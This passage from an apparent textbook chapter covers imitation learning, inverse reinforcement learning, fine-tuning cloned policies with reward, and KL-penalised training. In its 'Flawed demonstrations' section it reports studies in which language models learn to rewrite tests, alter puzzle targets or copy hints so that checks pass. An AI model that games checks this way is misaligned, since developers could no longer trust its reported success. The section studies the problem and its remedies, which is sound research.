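| Each step can earn up to 1 | Proportional to *T* | Proportional to *T*² |

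If a policy uses a separate rule for each step, it has more rules to learn in a longer task, which brings back a factor of *T*. Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, so they belong in the column with less growth. For policies that share parameters in this way, Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall in normalised reward stayed level or fell slightly as the task grew longer.

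The result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner can choose. That would fail if the demonstrator could see something the learner cannot, as the Mario planner could see the game's internal state. Demonstrators who act partly at random are also harder to copy, and if they are rewarded at every step, the quadratic penalty is sometimes unavoidable. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is often unstable in practice and that DAgger often helps, and conclude that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

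### Continuous actions

In practice, robots choose from a continuous range of actions. A language model can choose exactly the same next word as its demonstrator, but a robot that learns a steering angle from examples will get close to the right angle and almost never match it exactly. If a mistake is any action that differs from the demonstrator's, the robot makes one at almost every step, and theoretical bounds based on the number of mistakes are useless.

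Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. They consider learners that produce simple policies, which vary smoothly with the current state and add either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. On a family of problems they construct, any such learner has, in the worst case, an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own situations. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

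The systems in these problems are stable, meaning the effect of a small disturbance soon dies out if nobody intervenes. The clone's own corrections cause the trouble. For example, two machines may respond differently to the controls, each with an expert operator who keeps it steady, but the demonstrations are too similar for the learner to tell which machine it has. A policy that steadies one machine makes the other unstable, and each correction then enlarges the error. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would imitate either operator poorly. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to smaller final errors than any learned policy did.

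Inverse reinforcement learning cannot avoid this result if it uses only the recordings. Even knowing the reward function does not help without information about how the machine responds, which could be obtained by trying out the policy on the machine.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around the result. The learner can commit to short sequences of actions instead of reconsidering at every step (action chunking). It can also use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, so that its randomness depends on the situation. Both reduced the error in the simulation. Plain cloning is enough if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Exponential growth is therefore possible but not inevitable. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and it did no worse on longer tasks.

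### Causal confusion

A clone can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately and still rely on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the model trained without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but when the model is driving, the light doesn't come on until the car brakes.

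The same thing happens without a light if the model can tell what it did a moment ago. In a recorded drive of 200 steps with one 20-step stretch of braking, a model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and ends. It is therefore 99% accurate, but on the road it would never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

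Causal confusion can make a model drive worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues report results from Wang and others, who trained driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
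| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with past positions predicted a driver's actions better but had almost twice as many collisions. The usual way of choosing between models, by testing them on demonstrations held back from training, would have picked the model that collided more often. De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in standard control tasks and Atari games.

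Their remedy is to find out which inputs the demonstrator responds to. They train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs and treat each subset as a hypothesis about which inputs the demonstrator uses. Ten inputs give 1,024 hypotheses, and the recordings alone may not be enough to distinguish them. The algorithm then either asks the demonstrator what to do in situations where the hypotheses predict different actions, or runs the resulting policies and compares their returns. The first method took far fewer queries than DAgger. The second requires a reward function but no further help from the demonstrator, so it is a simple case of using a reward to resolve an ambiguity in the demonstrations.

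Later methods try to avoid both requirements. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while demonstrating the task to train the clone to attend to the same parts of the image. Combining it with an earlier method, which randomly hides whole objects from the clone during training, works better than the earlier method alone.

### Skill, body and coverage

A perfect copy has the demonstrator's faults. The cloned parcel robot, for example, earns −4.3 instead of −4 because it copies its demonstrator's occasional use of route A. Guarantees for cloning have the same limitation. Foster and colleagues measure how far the clone falls short of the demonstrator, without assuming that the demonstrator performs well.

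A copy can do better than its demonstrator when the demonstrator makes only occasional mistakes. If the parcel robot always took the route its demonstrator chose most often, it would take B every time and earn −4. This works because the demonstrator was usually right, and it would not help if the demonstrator had been in a hurry on most days.

Information about the quality of demonstrations can also help. If someone ranks several imperfect demonstrations from worst to best, a learner can look for what improves along the ranking and continue in that direction. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that earlier work found conditions under which the learner can outperform the best demonstration this way. They instead use a stated upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. If the demonstrators'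 mistakes are varied enough and certain other conditions hold, these limits are enough to identify the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

An action that suits the demonstrator's body may not suit another. The two machines described by Simchowitz and colleagues are an extreme case, since each operator's policy would destabilise the other's machine. A person who controls an unfamiliar robot arm by joystick may also perform badly for reasons unrelated to the task. Designers can avoid part of this problem by having the demonstrator move the robot's arm by hand, so that the robot can make every recorded movement.

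Demonstrations cover only the situations the expert encounters, however skilled the expert is. The training hall has no glass, so an expert who works only there never steers the parcel robot around it, however many deliveries they record. DAgger would not help, because the clone would not encounter glass there either. A clone may still steer around glass in the later hall if it already knows something about glass, as a large pretrained model might, but that knowledge would not come from the demonstrations.

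### What a choice leaves open

An inferred reward function can carry over to new situations, but demonstrations seldom determine which reward function is the right one. Suppose the parcel robot knows that its reward function has the form

R = −m × (minutes) − p × (people) − g × (glass)

but does not know the weights. Its demonstrator takes B, which needs four minutes, instead of A, which needs two and passes close to people. If B is at least as good as A, then −4m ≥ −2m − p, and so

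p ≥ 2m

The robot can infer only that the penalty for passing close to people is at least twice the penalty for a minute. The weight for glass does not appear in the inequality. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number would not change any choice, so one can set *m* to 1. The true weights are then 5 for people and 20 for glass, but other weights fit equally well.

| Penalty for people | Penalty for glass | Choice in the training hall | Choice in the later hall | True return in the later hall |
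|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | B | D | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | B | E | −7 |
| 5 | 0 | B | C | −23 |

All these reward functions explain the demonstration perfectly, but in the later hall each leads to a different route, and together they cover every available route. Repeating the same demonstration would not rule out any of these functions.

The *feasible set* contains all the reward functions that are consistent with the information given. For a demonstrator who acts optimally, Kim and colleagues define it through the occupancy measure. If μ_D is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward function *R* belongs to the feasible set when

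sum of μ_D(s, a) × R(s, a) ≥ sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

for every occupancy measure μ that some policy could produce. In other words, no policy has a higher return than the demonstrator's under *R*. Every policy adds one such condition, and each condition is linear in the rewards, so standard methods can search the set efficiently.

The feasible set always includes uninformative reward functions. If every state and action earns the same reward, all policies have the same return, so any behaviour is optimal. Designers therefore need another criterion for choosing within the set. In their original work on the problem, Ng and Russell looked for reward functions under which the demonstrator's behaviour is better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Kim and colleagues also add requirements to exclude uninformative rewards.

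More demonstrations can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it, as long as the assumptions about the demonstrators are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if they spend enough time in states or on actions missing from the existing data, and if the stated limit on their suboptimality is tight enough. The same reasoning motivates intersecting the feasible sets from different kinds of sources, such as demonstrations and a written reward function.

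Ambiguity does no harm if the robot only has to repeat the behaviour in the same place, since an informative reward function from the feasible set is enough. It matters when the robot uses the inferred reward elsewhere, or when the aim is to learn what the person really wants.

### Assumptions about the demonstrator

The inequality for *p* assumed that the demonstrator chose the better route. In the training hall, the demonstrator took B nine times and A once, when in a hurry. That one delivery would lead a robot that assumed perfect behaviour to infer that *p* is exactly 2, because an optimal demonstrator would use both routes only if they were equally good. With the correct penalty for glass, the robot would then choose E in the later hall, although D is the best route.

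Kim and colleagues' approach allows for such lapses. The demonstrator's average return was 0.3 below the best possible. If the robot is told only that the shortfall is at most 0.3, the feasible values of *p* run from about 1.7 to 5. This range includes the true value but also values for which E is the better route.

Most researchers instead assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. In the usual version, the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × return), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The observed odds of 9 to 1 then imply that β × (*p* − 2) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The penalty the robot infers from the same ten deliveries therefore depends on how error-prone it assumes the demonstrator is. If it assumes that β is 1, it infers a penalty of 4.2 and takes D in the later hall. If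 it assumes that β is 2, it infers 3.1 and takes E.

In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's aims and habits cannot both be learned from a single set of behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations (reported in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). For example, the parcel robot's demonstrator may dislike passing close to people and usually choose well, or may want to pass close to people and usually choose badly. Both theories fit the deliveries, and the second, though strange, is hardly more complicated than the first. To rule it out, the designer must assume something about how people act.

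Any assumption about how a demonstrator's preferences lead to their actions will be partly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models are well known to be inaccurate in most applications. People discount the future inconsistently, misjudge risks and have false beliefs about how things work.

*Human irrationality* (2021) shows what can happen when a robot's model of a person does not match the person's behaviour. In one example, a person on a grid can see only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because a distant one is out of view. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Across the simulations, using the wrong model harmed the inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. When the robot's model accounted for the irrationality, some kinds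 even made the person's aims easier to infer.

The robot may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If route A was closed on the day of the recording, taking B is not evidence of how the demonstrator feels about passing close to people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier work found this type of mistake can be catastrophic.

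### How much do small errors matter?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, and Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically.

Suppose a demonstrator very slightly prefers route B to route A. Under the Boltzmann model, they choose almost at random, as does someone with an equally slight preference for A. A tiny error in estimating how often they choose each route can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that a similar problem affects every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, even if the designer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

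Another result concerns the discount factor γ. Even the smallest error in it can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which means that the inferred reward function may be almost unrelated to the true one. The reason lies in potential-based shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. A learner who believes that this factor is γ₁ therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator's reward contains a term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the true discount factor is γ₂, the same term equals

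[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the rest is a real reward for reaching s′. With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, this reward is 10 points, which could easily outweigh the rest of the reward function. An error in the robot's model of how actions affect the environment has a similar effect. But the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, because such an error only multiplies the whole reward function by a constant. The parcel robot was an exception because its weight for minutes was already fixed at 1.

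Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model does but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. However, the construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

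They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it excludes cases in which an action becomes less attractive as some reward weight rises and then becomes more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × D

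where *D* is the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *c* is larger when the condition holds more strongly. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, with both artificial biases and recordings of real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

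Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, whereas real data usually allow many. They add that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Skalse and Abate also point out that the squared error can mislead, since two reward functions with very small weights can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

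The two results are compatible. The large errors found by Skalse and Abate depend on the learner being free to consider almost any reward function, including ones with huge hidden potentials. Hong and colleagues exclude that ambiguity by assumption. If the designer can list a few features in advance, as for the parcel robot, there is little room for a hidden potential, and Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result is the better guide. The list must then contain everything that matters, because a robot whose list omits glass can walk across glass even if it estimates the other weights perfectly.

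### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or whether the person was too busy to control it. A robot could reduce this ambiguity by asking about it, and the paper presents a method for doing so.

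The method assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant when they pay attention to it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or did not matter. It then names the features the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it infers the reward function, it gives more weight to the original demonstrations for the features the person attended to at first, and to the new ones for the features it asked about.

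In simulation, the robot received ten initial demonstrations and up to five more. Asking about the features the method identified generally led to a better reward function than asking about random features. A language model removed irrelevant objects, such as a fork, from the list of candidates.

Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot perform the task as it currently understood it, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the result improved by 0.021 when participants heard the feature, fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance, and fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people liked it best, five preferred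 watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

The improvement depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it weighted all demonstrations equally, naming the feature lowered the result by 0.017, about as much as the alternatives did. So much of the benefit seems to have come from information about what the person was paying attention to. The robot always named the correct feature, so the experiment did not test whether the method can identify neglected features from real people's demonstrations.

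The method can only detect omissions that make a feature vary too much. In the parcel robot's training hall, for example, the number of times a route crosses glass is always zero, whether the demonstrator cares about glass or has never thought of it.

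## Demonstrations first, reward second

Demonstrations and a reward function can each supply what the other leaves out, as with the Python repairs. Using both also helps the agent learn. Demonstrations give it a workable start, and because a reward function scores results, the agent can go on to outperform its demonstrator. *RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for robots, arguing that the quality and coverage of the demonstrations limit a cloned policy, while reinforcement learning from scratch often needs too much exploration to be practical on long tasks.

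The most common way to combine demonstrations and rewards is to train the agent first by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that AlphaGo learned this way. Its developers trained a network to predict 30 million expert moves, then improved it through self-play.

### Why a weak start is enough

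Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The chance that 16 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If behavioural cloning on demonstrations first raises the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

The difference matters because some algorithms learn by comparing attempts with one another. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used one of these to train the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

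advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. The untrained agent would need about 63 groups to get one with a success, while the cloned agent would usually need only one or two.

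A policy cloned from demonstrations can succeed 10% of the time while still making many mistakes. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row, a policy that gets each move right 80% of the time completes it in about 11% of runs. That success rate is far too low for a product, but it is a good starting point for learning from reward.

Some algorithms need a better initial policy than others. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned cloned policies on simulated manipulation tasks. An existing method often failed when the cloned policy succeeded only about 10% of the time, but learned the same task from a better clone. Their own method was less sensitive to the quality of the cloned policy.

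### Keeping the demonstrations in use

The agent can keep using the demonstrations after cloning. Hester and colleagues did this with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). Q-learning estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, moving each estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

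This rule goes wrong if the buffer holds only demonstrations. The demonstrator tried few of the available actions, so the estimates for the rest are arbitrary. The rule picks the highest estimate, which may belong to an action nobody has tried, and the error then spreads to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore add an imitation loss:

loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_D)

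Here *a*_D is the demonstrator's action, and the margin *m*(*a*) is zero for that action and positive for all others. Suppose the margin is 1, the demonstrated action has a value of 5, and an untried one has a value of 7. The loss is then (7 + 1) − 5 = 3. It reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 1 higher than that of every other action.

After this first phase, the agent starts playing and adds its own steps to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The imitation loss still applies to the demonstrations, while the agent learns from reward on all the data.

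Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar algorithm without demonstrations on 41 of them, and the other algorithm took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also had a higher average score than pure imitation on 39 games, but it beat the best human demonstration on only 14. An earlier algorithm that put human play in the buffer, but had neither a cloning phase nor an imitation loss, played only slightly better than a random agent.

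A second approach adds an imitation term that fades. It is known as DAPG, for "demonstration augmented policy gradient", and *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) gives its update rule. After cloning, each training step changes the policy's parameters in the direction

sum over the agent's own steps of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) + sum over demonstrated steps of w × ∇ log π(a | s)

The expression ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the change in parameters that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. In the first sum, the advantage *A* is positive for actions that turned out better than average, so those actions become more likely. The second sum is ordinary behaviour cloning. Its weight *w* shrinks towards zero during training, so the agent is guided by imitation early on but learns almost entirely from reward by the end.

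*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DAPG and tested it on a simulated five-fingered hand that had to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), each task used only 25 demonstrations, which a person recorded with a sensor glove. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations could solve the tasks only after the researchers had shaped the rewards extensively, and the hand then moved unnaturally. With DAPG, the hand needed up to 30 times less experience, trained in under five hours and moved more like a person's.

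*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that DAPG can outperform the demonstrations and still keep their style. The reward for moving a ball does not depend on style. The agent probably keeps the demonstrated style because changing it would not increase the reward.

### Robots that practise

Since 2025, researchers have applied this method to large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations of many tasks on many robots, but they are rarely reliable enough to use as they are.

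*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a model and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task until it succeeds at least about 40% of the time. The robot then practises the task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. At each decision, the model generates several short sequences of movements, and a second, smaller network generates a limited edit to each one. The robot carries out whichever original or edited sequence has the highest estimated value. A person can take over during training to correct the robot.

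They ran all the methods on four of their eight tasks. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Task | Cloning only | Cloning plus human corrections | Reinforcement learning from scratch | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping an egg | 16 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| Picking up a cube | 22 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
| Pool shot | 23 | 14 | 1 | 30 |
| Inserting a flower | 14 | 24 | 8 | 30 |

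The full method also succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the other four tasks. Across all eight tasks, it needed an average of 19 minutes of practice. A robot with a true success rate of 90.5% would succeed 30 times in a row 5% of the time, so the result on any one task doesn't rule out occasional failures. But 240 successes in 240 trials make a high overall failure rate unlikely.

The column for human corrections shows what the reward contributed, because that method uses no reward. It is a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. It averaged 22.1 successes across the eight tasks, against 20.5 for cloning alone, but did worse on the pool shot. The comparison with learning from scratch is harder to interpret. That method also used human corrections, but it had a different learning algorithm, and with more practice it reached 27 successes on the cube and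 13 on the pool shot.

Longer tasks take more practice. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward deducted a point for every step and a large amount for failure. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used it to label each recorded action as better or worse than a set threshold, then trained the policy on all the actions and their labels. In use, the robot always receives the "better" label, so it can learn from poor attempts without copying them.

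Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and mixed laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after cloning. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the mixed laundry. In one run, it made espresso for 13 hours. For the boxes, each of two rounds of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human help. At the ten minutes allowed per box, a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time. Output per hour fell after the first round and reached double its starting level only after the second.

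Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little. It relies on random variation in its policy and on human corrections, which is reasonable only if the cloned policy already does roughly the right thing. Learning can be much harder when the cloned policy is weak, as results from October 2026 show. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues worked with a robot that must coordinate a moving base and an arm. They kept the cloned policy fixed and trained a second one to correct it. About half an hour of practice raised average success from 39% to 75%. On the hardest task, combined picking and placing, success rose only from 22.5% to 40%.

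### DeepSeek-R1 with and without starting demonstrations

Some language models can learn from reward without demonstrations, so they can be used to study what demonstrations add. Guo and colleagues trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

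This was possible because the model started with a success rate of 15.6%. At that rate, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 93% of the time, if all questions are equally hard. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial success rate to the base model's training on ordinary web pages and books, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. R1-Zero had therefore already imitated an enormous amount of human writing, and skipped only the demonstrations made specifically for the task.

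R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers began training the main model, R1, on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They followed this with reinforcement learning, a larger round of supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the starting examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
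|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The starting examples mainly taught the model how to respond. They account for most of its lead over R1-Zero in instruction following, where the first round of reinforcement learning hardly changed its score. In mathematics, the examples raised the base model's AIME score well above 15.6%, but not as high as reward alone had raised R1-Zero's.

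Guo and colleagues suspect that demonstrations can limit exploration. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model reason, so a model that imitates them may be slower to discover these habits. R1's final scores stayed below R1-Zero's on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the two models differed in other ways. For example, R1 was also rewarded for staying in one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

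### When the reward takes over

Once the second stage optimises the reward alone, the demonstrations affect which solution the agent finds, but they no longer define the task. The parcel robot makes this easy to calculate. Its demonstrator took the better route, B, on nine deliveries out of ten. Suppose the robot maximises its expected return plus *w* times the average log-probability of those ten choices. If *p* is its probability of taking B, the true reward gives an expected return of −7 + 3*p*, and the best *p* for a positive *w* satisfies

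3 + w × [ 0.9/p − 0.1/(1 − p) ] = 0

With a reward based on minutes alone, the expected return is −2 − 2*p*, so −2 replaces the 3.

| Weight of imitation, *w* | Share of B under the true reward | Share of B under a reward for speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 88% |
| 1 | 97% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 4% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Fading out the imitation removes the demonstrator's one lapse under the true reward, but under the faulty reward it removes the nine good choices and makes the robot repeat the lapse every time. A lasting penalty for leaving the cloned policy would limit how far the robot moves from the demonstrations, though it would also preserve some of the lapse under the true reward.

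Training with reward after demonstrations worked well for Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding robot. After cloning, it often failed a strict test that required the collar to face up. Amin and colleagues counted a collar facing down as a failure and let the robot practise for two rounds of 600 attempts, without new demonstrations. It then passed 97% of the time.

DeepSeek's developers were more cautious with tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable way to check the output. For these tasks they relied on human-annotated examples and used a learned reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training with it could lead to reward hacking.

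### Flawed demonstrations

A few bad demonstrations can do a lot of harm if the reward also accepts the bad behaviour. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers used only for measurement, is 1 if the model solved the original puzzle.

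They first trained eight models on the proxy reward without demonstrations, and only two learned to cheat. They then collected about 16,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. As is common practice, they kept only the demonstrations that passed the test. This removed honest failures but not successful cheats, which made up 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples.

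Fine-tuning on these examples left the models' cheating rates near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before. Some models stopped giving correct solutions they had previously been able to find. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and several smaller models cheated only modestly. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples to between 5% and 20%, three small models also learned to cheat, most slowly at the lowest share.

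The arithmetic that makes demonstrations useful for exploration also applies to cheating. If a model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts, about 18% of groups of 16 include at least one cheating attempt. If the model copies o4-mini's tendency to cheat on puzzles it cannot solve, a cheating attempt may be the only one in its group that earns a reward, and it then receives the full advantage of 3.9.

The demonstrations also seem to have determined how the models cheated. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause. Damani and colleagues used the same puzzle with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations.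 Training on the proxy reward alone again quickly led to cheating, but a reward for resembling the demonstrations largely prevented it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how the initial share of cheating affects later training. Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are cheats. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct answers, cheats and rejected answers. If training follows the reward exactly and in very small steps, then

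rate of change of log(cheats / correct answers) = p(1 − p) × [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² ]

The last term is never negative and grows with *q*, so a larger initial share of cheats pushes harder towards more cheating. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours cheats even more. In a small simulated problem, accuracy rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were initially cheats, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the start when 50% were.

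They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the check covered only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that would fail the check. After 20 short rounds of reinforcement learning, the share of answers that passed the check had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

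The check rewarded correct answers and copied hints equally, so copying probably prevailed because one simple habit works on every prompt. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication model, training similarly amplified a wrong answer that the check accepted on many questions. With a second mixture, containing 40% correct solutions and 40% copied hints, accuracy ended at 0.5%. These mixtures contain far more cheating than a developer would normally let through, so they are better evidence of how the process works than of how often it happens.

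In both experiments, the remedy was information that the faulty check did not provide. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of what the check accepted is not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. So during training they looked up whether each answer in a random quarter of the accepted ones was correct, and used the results to discourage cheating. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they looked up all the accepted answers.

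## Maximising reward while staying close to demonstrated behaviour

A designer can also use demonstrations to restrain the agent throughout training. The designer chooses a reference policy, a policy trusted as a starting point and often cloned from demonstrations. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

The reasoning is that people choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. On the simulated highway, for example, average speed failed as a proxy when cars stopped on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do. If a proxy is accurate for demonstrated behaviour, an agent that stays close to that behaviour should increase the true reward when it increases the proxy reward.

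### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the training objective as

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over all answers x of π(x) × log[ π(x) / π_ref(x) ]

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *x*, and π_ref(*x*) is the probability that the reference policy gives it. A larger β strengthens the penalty, and developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The proxy is typically a reward function learned from human judgements of the reference policy's answers. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those, and the learned function's errors should be small on such answers.

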